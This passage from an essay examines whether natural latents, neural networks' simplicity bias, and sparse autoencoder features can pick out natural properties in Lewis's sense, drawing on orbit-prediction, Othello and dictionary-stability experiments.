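Someone must also divide the world into parts. As the coin example showed, parts that are too small may share nothing worth naming. Similarly, a post by Wentworth and Lorell, also called *Natural Latents*, notes that one dog is a poor guide to dogs in general. But any large random set of dogs gives a good estimate of their typical size, shape and so on, so these general facts are a natural latent over large sets. The same method gives a natural latent for Schwarz's chavens, the things that are either cherries or ravens. We can learn the general facts about both from any large random mixture of cherries and ravens, and given those facts the mixtures are independent. To exclude chavens,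 we have to start with parts that contain only one kind of thing or look for finer structure inside the mixtures.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* takes the second course. It allows a separate variable for every subset of the observations, instead of one for the whole collection, and penalises a model for attaching information to observations it is irrelevant to. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that natural latents are a special case, and illustrates the theory with 36 points that fall into four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good condensation has variables for the positions of the clusters and of the groups. Any two perfect condensations agree about these variables in the sense that each concept, taken together with the more general ones above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other. This would separate the facts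 about cherries from the facts about ravens, but someone must still list the individual observations.

### How much error to allow

Exact natural latents almost never exist. In the coin example, either coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so a batch never reveals the bias with certainty, and only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects redundancy with a measure of common information due to Gács and Körner, and mediation with one due to Wyner. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, which they generally aren't. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Whether a natural latent exists therefore depends on how much error we tolerate, which the theory doesn't specify.

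The tolerance has caused trouble in the mathematics as well. Wentworth and Lorell have also worked with a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that once we know one part, we learn nothing more about the latent variable from the other. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. If the two signs nearly always occur together, checking your skin after the mirror adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. You know only which side of the fogging point it is on, and this coarser variable satisfies the stronger form of redundancy.

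That post offered a flawed proof that such a coarser variable always exists, with an error at most nine times as large. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the mistake, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes cases in which the error at the faulty step has no upper limit. The mistake did not affect the theorem that mediating variables determine redundant ones, but it did affect how widely the theorem applies, because many familiar quantities, like the exact temperature of the room, satisfy only the weaker form.

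In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* presented a new proof, written with AI systems and verified by the proof checker Lean, that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon lowered the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two parts. But if the original errors add up to 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees only that the new ones add up to less than 0.96 bits, nearly the whole bit that separates the two coins. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the guarantee useful.

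### Abstractions that depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar. Two learners with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera, won't both form a concept of blue. Different goals can also lead to different concepts, which the post illustrates with a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels that start out randomly black or white. A player who scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half will learn to distinguish the halves, while one who scores for a white rim and a black centre will learn to distinguish the rim from the centre. If the hypothesis applies only to learners with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

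In the discussion that followed, Wentworth accepted only the restriction to similar surroundings. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once they were able to build instruments. On this view, Avni's Martian, who hears a beep for grue things, would eventually build a device that measures wavelength. Wentworth said that one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis would be if capable learners with different goals failed to converge, though their goals do need to reward general-purpose abilities. Each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker or more specialised learners may use only some of them. A learner could do without any of them, but only by using vastly more computation or data.

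The reply deals with the pixel game fairly well. Because the pixels start out random, no part of the grid carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is a constant. The halves and the rim come from the scoring rules. If both players used the same grid, each would have a reason to learn the other's distinctions in order to predict the other's moves. So the game shows that learners form some concepts that aren't natural latents, which the hypothesis allows. But the appeal to general ability makes the hypothesis hard to test. Unless we can measure capability without counting natural concepts, a defender can always answer that a learner who lacks a supposedly natural concept isn't capable enough yet.

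### Choices in coarse-graining

Coarse-graining a system means grouping many of its detailed states together and tracking only which group it is in. Describing a gas by its temperature is one example. The laws governing the molecules don't determine how to group the states, and someone who cared only about the position of one molecule might group them differently. Even the entropy of a gas, on one standard definition, depends on how finely a physicist divides up its possible states.

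Chaos limits this freedom. Small differences between the molecules' paths grow so quickly that, after a short time, we can't use ordinary measurements of the gas to locate a molecule any better than we could from temperature, pressure and volume. Even someone with an unusual interest in that molecule can discard more information but can't replace these variables with different ones that predict as well. This argument depends on the precision of the measurements, because an observer who could measure every molecule precisely enough could predict more than the usual variables allow. Temperature is natural for observers whose instruments are much coarser than that, which includes all of us but not every possible observer.

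Sometimes there are several good ways to coarse-grain a system, and their variables don't correspond one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) considers a path that moves up or down at random at each step. We can summarise the path by recording its position at a few cut points, then at more cut points between those, and so on. Someone who chooses different cut points gets different variables, but each variable in one scheme is roughly determined by a small number of variables in the other. Alice and Bob could still translate, but Bob would need a short phrase for each of Alice's words. A theory of eligibility must specify which single property a word stands for, and the theorems for this case don't settle that.

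### Shared variables and Lewis's naturalness

Natural latents avoid some of the worst problems with length of definition. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature, although their microscopic make-up has nothing in common. In each case, we can look for the variable that distant chunks share without defining it in terms of particles. Adding layers of particles below the quarks wouldn't change the latents, as long as observable things behaved as before. A fixed list of numbers also couldn't replace cats, as it does in Williams's Pythagorean worlds, because the list is a constant and so can't explain why one sighting of a cat helps to predict the next.

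But a natural latent needn't be natural in Lewis's sense, and the two counterexamples to compression apply here too. The contents of a telephone directory are a perfect natural latent over two copies of it, and if a fundamental property has only one instance, there may be no separate parts from which to recover it. Natural latents also change with the probabilities, but Lewis's natural properties don't. If the channel in the earlier example breaks, the message is no longer a natural latent.

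The notion is closer to what Weatherson calls epistemic naturalness, because a variable that we can recover from one part and use to predict another is a good basis for generalising. It may also help to explain reference without Lewis's ranking. People who want strangers to understand them have a reason to use words for variables that the strangers can find for themselves, which fits Lewis's convention-based theory of language. But it doesn't fully answer Putnam, because the theorem assumes that the two learners' observations are already about the same parts of the same world, and Putnam asked what makes that so.

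## What trained networks find simple, and why it may not be what is natural

The results on natural latents concern idealised learners, but real networks have biases, including the *learned simplicity prior*, which leads them to some well-fitting functions before others. We can observe this prior without first choosing a reference machine, because the network itself serves as one. If the functions networks learn mostly involve natural properties, we could rank properties by how easily networks learn them.

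### What "simple" means for a network

Researchers use the word "simple" in at least four senses. They may call a function simple because many settings of the weights produce it, because networks learn it early in training or from few examples, because small weights are enough to compute it, or because the weights that compute it compress well.

A tiny network shows how some functions can come from more weight settings than others. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Each input has a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine possible settings. The network answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero.

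| The network answers yes | Settings that give this function |
|---|---|
| never | 4 |
| when the first input is on | 1 |
| when the second input is on | 1 |
| when either input is on | 1 |
| when only the first input is on | 1 |
| when only the second input is on | 1 |
| when exactly one input is on, whichever it is | 0 |

If we pick a setting at random, the function that ignores both inputs is four times as likely as any other. Large networks have far more redundancy of this kind. For example, if the next layer multiplies a neuron's output by zero, that neuron's weights can take any values without changing the function. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises several studies in which untrained networks with randomly chosen weights mostly computed simple, structured functions.

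Small weights have a more direct connection with program length. Engineers often shrink a network's weights slightly at each step of training, and Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a theorem that may help explain why this works. It concerns networks that apply the same layers over and over, and whose weights are all multiples of some fixed number. If the shortest program for a function has *K* bits, the smallest total weight that computes the function, in suitable units, is approximately

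*K* / log₂ *K*

and the ratio between the two approaches 1 as *K* grows. The idea of the proof is that we can describe a network with *n* non-zero weights by listing where they are, at about log₂ *n* bits each, and that the positions of the weights can store a program at the same rate.

The theorem doesn't help us compare short definitions, because it describes a limit for very long programs. If one function needs 10,000 bits and another 10,020, either might need the smaller weights. The result also holds only for networks that minimise the training objective perfectly. Musat's preliminary work suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions does not reproduce Solomonoff's prior, so a function that needs only small weights is not always one that many weight settings produce.

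*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks restricted to two-valued weights become algorithmically simpler as they train. But this result describes the network as a whole and doesn't identify the properties the network has learned.

### How strong the built-in preference is

The most detailed measurements come from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks with seven on-or-off inputs and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function came out. They then measured each function's complexity, *K*, by compressing the list of its 128 answers with a Lempel-Ziv method, a relative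 of those used for zip files. The probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit:

P(*f*) ∝ 2^−*K*(*f*)

Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but halves the probability of each one, so random weights produced functions of every complexity about equally often. If probability fell slightly more slowly with complexity *K*, as 2^−0.9*K*, functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20. Training would then mostly find complicated functions that fit the examples and fail elsewhere.

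To check that this preference is what makes networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by widening the spread of starting weights, which makes the outputs more chaotic in networks with a certain type of neuron. They trained networks with narrow and wide spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the narrow-spread networks, which had the stronger preference, made markedly fewer errors than the wide-spread ones. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the far larger number of complex functions.

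Drawing the starting weights from a wider range also increased errors on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs, although nobody can calculate all the probabilities in those systems. Mingard and colleagues add that recent progress in large models probably depends on further biases from the training procedure. So we have good evidence that small networks strongly prefer simplicity, but less evidence about how much this preference explains the behaviour of the largest models.

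They also suggest that networks succeed on so many scientific problems because their biases reflect something deep about the structure of nature. That would be encouraging for a detector, but Sterkenburg is sceptical of the step from this particular prior to simplicity in general. The experiment shows that the prior resembles the one associated with a popular compression method, but not which kinds of data suit it. That method also reads the 128 answers in a fixed order, so rearranging them would change some functions' scores.

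Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find a more general gap in such explanations. The guarantees of classical learning theory apply to whole classes of functions. Suppose we plot mangoes by colour and softness, and consider only straight lines that separate the good from the bad. This class is so limited that, once we have tasted enough mangoes, a line that sorts those well will probably sort the rest about as well. Large networks can fit almost anything, so these guarantees become useless, and researchers appeal instead to the simplicity of the single function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases. Calling it "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

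Musat derives guarantees from the size of the weights, using minimum description length. But such guarantees hold for any code we fix before seeing the data, including one with a short word for grue.

### Frequency and cheap proxies

How early a network learns a property also depends on how much the property helps with its particular data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this with the two-part code introduced earlier. If a network trains on *N* labelled examples, the cost of a model *p* is

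*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to record the labels because the model's predictions are imperfect.

Frequency therefore affects what a network learns, though it does not affect Lewis's ranking. Suppose learning to recognise a property takes 1,000 bits and saves one bit whenever the property is present. The network recovers the 1,000 bits after 10,000 examples if one in ten has the property, but only after a billion if one in a million does. So a network trained on holiday photographs will recognise cappuccinos long before it recognises a rare mineral.

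The formula also explains why networks rely on *shortcuts*, which are features that accompany the target in the training data and are easier to detect. Water birds mostly appear in photographs with water behind them, so a network can sort birds fairly well by looking at the background. Another network told huskies from wolves by the snow in the photographs. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce good vision, so if a very small network appears to solve a similarly hard problem, it is probably using a shortcut. If this is right, then for some tasks, the fact that a network learns a feature easily is evidence that the feature is only a proxy.

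With made-up numbers, suppose that colour costs 200 bits to learn and leaves 0.3 extra bits per example, while shape costs 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. Colour is the better choice until

*N* = (5,000 − 200) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 24,000

and shape is better after that. Marty and colleagues tested predictions of this kind on pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits also had colours that partly matched the right answer, and in some experiments a column of pixels at the edge contained a watermark. The pictures came from several groups, each with its own set of watermarks. To estimate the cost of a feature, the researchers trained networks on pictures in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra bits that the labels took before the networks had learned it.

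With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. When a watermark was available, they relied on shape for a while and then switched to the watermark, which predicted the labels better but would be useless in a new group of pictures. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, which strongly supports the formula in a simple setting. But the researchers measured description length by how quickly networks of the same sort learn, so the result doesn't show that features with short description lengths are simple in any language we could specify without the network.

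A proxy can be more natural than the target. Being red, for example, is surely more natural than being a numeral for a number below five. But which property networks learn first depends on how often red happens to coincide with small numbers, which is unrelated to how natural either property is.

### Input format and architecture

The tiny network with nine settings also illustrates the problem of green and grue. Suppose every stone is green or blue. The first input is on if the stone is green, and the second is on if someone first observes it after time *t*. One setting picks out the green stones, but none picks out the grue ones, because a stone is grue when exactly one of the inputs is on. If the network is rewired so that the first input is on when the stone is grue, one setting picks out the grue stones and none picks out the green ones. A second layer would let the network compute both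 functions, but one of them would still need only one input. By wiring up the inputs, the engineer has in effect chosen between machines A and B.

Cameras record wavelengths, which favours green, but for properties other than colours nobody knows in advance which format is right. The architecture also matters. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, random networks tend to have a characteristic level of complexity that is often, but not always, low. The experiments with wider starting weights show that changing a single setting can shift this level.

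### A network that predicts orbits

To test whether networks find natural properties, we need a case where everyone agrees on what they ought to find. Planetary motion is a good one, because mass is on everybody's list of natural properties, and Newton's law gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses and the distance between them:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. It had 109 million weights, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of what we would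 get by assuming that the planets stand still.

The researchers then tested how the network would generalise from a small amount of new data. They made 100 small datasets, in each of which the quantity to predict was a simple function of a planet's Newtonian state, meaning its mass and its position and velocity relative to the sun. They trained a copy of the network a little further on each dataset. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian states, its predictions should have been similar for similar states. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

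In a more direct test, they trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true values for our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true Newtonian states to a very basic method that copies the answers from the two most similar known cases. The formula search then recovered Newton's law all five times, which shows that it was possible to pass the test.

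One could object that orbits contain hardly any information about a planet's mass, because a light planet and a heavy planet follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. If a network learns only from orbits, nothing in that training would lead it to represent mass. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from every system in the later training, which is enough in principle to fix the missing constant. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion depends on the masses. That network did no better. In its best-fitting law, the force was proportional to *m*₁ and decreased exponentially with distance.

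In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial language models the coordinates of planets in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models had been trained on plenty of text about gravity. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones now exist, so this experiment is the weakest part of the evidence.

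Their work on the board game Othello suggests what networks learn instead. A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always proposed legal moves. The researchers trained it further on small datasets whose labels depended only on the position on the board. They then tested whether it gave the same answer for different games that had reached the same position, where it scored 0.70 out of 1, and different answers for different positions, where it scored 0.62. It was worse at separating two positions when both allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63). A network can predict legal moves without distinguishing positions that allow the same ones, so its training didn't encourage it to. Training for prediction favours the distinctions that the predictions require, which may differ from those in the underlying mechanism.

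### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the input format. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin as a list of numbers. These lists were arbitrary at the start of training, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. After training, the researchers could recover coordinates from the lists only roughly, with a fit of 0.86 where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

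They therefore gave new networks continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to stop small errors from accumulating. These networks predicted orbits better, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the orbit | Fit for the force | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 | better |
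| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 | worse |

When a network was given a long history of a planet's positions, its internal representations contained the dimensions and direction of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account, and when it was given only two positions, they contained the force. Two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics because they give the planet's location and velocity, which determine where it goes next.

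This is a real reply to the original result because it shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force without anyone building in Newton's law. But it doesn't show that trained networks can detect naturalness. The engineers got the Newtonian network by choosing a setting that suits Newtonian mechanics, and if they had chosen the setting that predicted best, they would have got a network that used ellipses. Every planet also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn to represent mass.

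The ellipse is not a gerrymandered property either. Two distant stretches of the same orbit share it, and either stretch is enough to work it out, whereas the force keeps changing. The orbit's shape is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent, by Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, than the force at any moment. This looks like an actual case of the gap Weatherson described between epistemic and metaphysical naturalness, because the ellipse is an excellent basis for generalising about where the planet will be but doesn't appear in the fundamental laws.

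### Predictive features that people cannot see

Networks also use features that people don't notice. When researchers added noise too faint for people to see to a photograph of a panda, a network classified the picture as a gibbon. Such *adversarial examples* once looked like plain errors, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them involve features that do predict the label. Freiesleben (2023) explains their finding in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. Well-trained networks pick up patterns that remain reliable in new, unaltered pictures, even though people don't use them. The fine texture of a sweater, for instance, may be a very good sign that something is a sweater, but people find the shape easier to see from a distance.

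Cameron Buckner has connected these features with the old problem of natural kinds, the categories that exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. The features might be artefacts, products of how we collect and process the data, or they might be real patterns in the world that people have missed. Artefacts can be predictive too, so a feature's predictive success doesn't show which it is. For example, many colour prints from the 1970s have turned reddish as their dyes faded, so a reddish tint is a good sign that a photograph shows a scene from that decade. The tint would keep predicting the decade for new photographs from the same albums, even though the scenes themselves were no redder than today's.

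We can help distinguish real patterns from artifacts of an instrument by changing the instrument. A texture in pictures of pandas should also appear with other cameras and under a microscope if it comes from the fur, but it should vanish with a different camera if it comes from the way the first one stores images. We would have good reason to think a feature that passes this check is real, though real patterns can be more or less natural.

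A detector that ranks the hidden features above familiar properties is mistaken if those features are artefacts, but if they are real patterns, the ranking may be right and our intuitions too narrow. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than concepts that they do. Freiesleben also reports Florian Boge's view that networks develop only stand-ins for concepts, though some may stand in for meaningful scientific concepts that nobody has yet.

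Ordinary words probably don't refer to these features, even if they are natural. People still call the altered picture a panda, and Freiesleben argues that the animal's shape should override any gibbon-like texture. On Lewis's theory, such firm usage would outweigh a good deal of extra eligibility.

The hidden features are also hard to study. A common way to look for a concept in a network is to collect pictures with and without it and find what separates the network's responses to the two sets. But we can't collect examples of a concept that nobody has. The searches for force and ellipses have the same limitation, because the researchers knew from physics what to look for.

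### Whether more varied training would help

Most of these failures come from narrow training, and the best argument for a detector is that broad training would remove them. If we add drawings of water birds and photographs of them on land and in zoos, the background no longer reliably indicates the kind of bird. If the network also has to predict what the birds eat and how they sound, the benefit of a feature that helps with every task far outweighs the complexity of representing it. A proxy remains useful only if it accompanies the target in all of these settings, and very few gerrymandered properties will. This resembles Gómez Sánchez's view that a property is natural if it figures in laws beyond those that define it.

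There is some evidence for this. In the formula from Marty and colleagues, more varied groups of pictures make a proxy less accurate, so the network needs less data before it switches to the better feature. They also suggest that earlier training on varied data makes complex but reliable features easier to learn later. Freiesleben points out that networks trained on one set of images are commonly adapted to another task with little new data, which would not work if they had learned only the quirks of the first set. The Othello networks also benefited from their training, despite their poor scores. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves identified which player had more pieces on the board 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

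But adding more data doesn't necessarily make it more varied. In the watermark experiment, additional pictures from the same groups eventually made the networks switch from the reliable feature to the unreliable one. Varying the cases is also not enough if the task stays the same. The orbit network trained on ten million different solar systems, but it only had to predict positions, which didn't require Newton's law. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would train one network on orbits, tides, collisions and weighing scales, all of which involve mass, and then repeat the probe. If that network applied a single law of gravity to all five samples of solar systems, that would be much better evidence for the detector than any so far.

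Variety in the data can also rule out a proxy only if the proxy and the target differ somewhere in that data. A large collection of photographs and text covers many subjects, but people chose all of them, and the photographs all came from instruments people built. An artefact shared by all the instruments will look just like a property of the world. Similarly, before time *t*, no variety of emeralds, cameras or tasks can distinguish green from grue.

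## Which features inside a model could be scored

A detector also needs a list of candidates to rank. In the orbit experiments, researchers knew from physics to look for forces and ellipses. To learn which properties a model favours without such a list, we would first have to divide its representations into features, and the ranking depends on how we do this. For example, being a blue square takes two features to express if blue and square are separate features, but only one if there is a feature for blue squares. So it matters whether a model has a privileged set of features or the researcher chooses one.

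### Directions and neurons

The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, represents each word or word fragment as a list of 768 numbers at every layer. Each way of weighting these numbers defines a direction, so there are infinitely many directions. Researchers often find the direction for a property by averaging the representations of texts that have it and subtracting the average for texts that lack it, but they have to choose the property first.

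Neurons do form a definite list. Roughly, each neuron in a language model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the current representation and applies a fixed function to the result. The neuron's output then scales a fixed list of numbers, which the model adds back into the representation. But Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are poor units for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

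The usual explanation was *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, which researchers train to recover such features from the first. It takes in a representation *h*, converts it into a much longer list *z* whose entries are mostly zero, and uses *z* to compute an approximation of *h*, written *ĥ*:

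*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The *W*s and *b*s are adjustable weights, and in the basic version σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α*S*(*z*)

averaged over a large number of representations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. *S*(*z*) penalises lists with many or large non-zero entries, and α sets the size of the penalty. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. After training, each position in *z* counts as one feature, and the corresponding column of *W*_dec is its direction. Researchers call the whole set a *dictionary*, and they label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.

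Nothing in this formula mentions naturalness. Researchers penalise active features because they hope that sparse descriptions will be easier for people to understand.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Maximising sparsity alone leads to absurd results. The sparsest dictionary has a separate feature for every possible text, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the representations instead. If *L* features out of *D* are active, and recording the strength of each takes *B* bits, the description takes at most about

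*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits, because we also have to identify the active features. Their example compares three ways of describing GPT-2's representations, with *B* set to 7.

| Features | Active at once | Total | Bits per word or fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 768 numbers themselves | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| a published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| one for every text of 128 words or fragments | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

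The first row needs no bits to identify features because all of them are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently by multiplying two quantities that their formula adds. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way. The comparison unfairly favors it, since its reconstructions lose about 7% of the variation. On the other hand, the table leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, and the last row would need an astronomical number of them.

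They also tried the method on pictures of handwritten digits. Very sparse dictionaries contained features that looked like whole digits, and very dense ones contained small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that several digits share, and this seems the most natural of the three divisions.

### Why large dictionaries split features

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three, including one that responded to the letters and another that responded to the digits. Some splitting adds useful detail, but the sparsity penalty also encourages splitting that adds no information.

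Suppose that 10% of pictures contain something blue, 10% contain a square, and whenever a picture contains both, the blue thing is the square. One dictionary has a feature for blue and a feature for square. Another has three features, for blue things that aren't square, squares that aren't blue, and blue squares. Both can reconstruct every picture's representation equally well. Following Ayonrinde and colleagues, we can add up the bits needed to record whether each feature is active. A feature active with probability *p* takes −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits on average.

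| Pictures with a blue square | Average active: two features | Average active: three features | Bits: two features | Bits: three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-feature dictionary is sparser in both rows because a blue square activates one feature instead of two. The sparsity penalty therefore favours splitting even in the first row, where colour and shape are independent. In this example, description length favours splitting only if blue squares appear in at least about one picture in forty.

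This is an improvement, but the answer still depends on how often blue things are square, which has nothing to do with how natural either property is. It also depends on recording each feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can understand one feature without checking the others. A code that accounted for correlations would need 0.680 bits in the second row for either dictionary, because the two carry the same information. Without the requirement, the two dictionaries tie on description length, just as green and grue did when their definitions were equally long in both directions.

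Description length does better with general and specific properties. Since all birds are animals, a standard autoencoder can keep fewer features active by having one for birds and one for other animals. The second resembles Gómez Sánchez's truncated pain, because it arbitrarily leaves out some animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest recording first whether there is an animal, and only then whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits and restores a feature for animals in general.

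Larger dictionaries do more than refine smaller ones, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed. Others duplicated existing features and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed those existing features. Some duplicates resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, as a feature for blue squares would resemble both a feature for blue and a feature for squares.

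Leask and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the directions in a dictionary to see whether its features had parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend using whichever size suits the task. A property can therefore gain or lose its place on a detector's list when the dictionary's size changes.

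### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's features also depend on its random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They matched the two autoencoders' features one to one, making the average similarity between partners as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the weights that reconstruct it.

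Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less. One shared feature in Pythia responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often". An unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match responded to characters inside longer words. Many unshared features were easy to describe, so a clear label doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

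The results look better for features that do recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings.

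As a control, the researchers repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, but many of the remaining features still received automatic labels that scored well. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, and recurrence across seeds is better evidence.

Many unstable features may come from different ways of dividing up the same region, much as two maps can cover the same streets with grids at different angles. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the autoencoders found roughly the same region each time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different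 runs occupied much the same region. A detector could rank such regions instead of individual features, but a region contains many properties, and a theory of eligibility has to specify which of them a word stands for.

Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the penalty in the formula above, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction captured 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for TopK. So researchers can get more agreement by accepting a less accurate reconstruction. Since all the autoencoders were applied to the same trained network, even perfect agreement would show only that the features belong to that network. If the network relied on a shortcut, such as identifying wolves by the snow in their photographs, that shortcut might appear as a feature with every seed.

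### Matching features between models

Comparing autoencoders trained on different models is harder. The models' representations may have different lengths, and the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore have to compare how the features respond to the same inputs instead of just measuring the angle between two directions. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Junxuan Wang and others, who identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. This is some evidence that the same features can occur in different models, but finding some matches is a much weaker result than finding the same dictionary.

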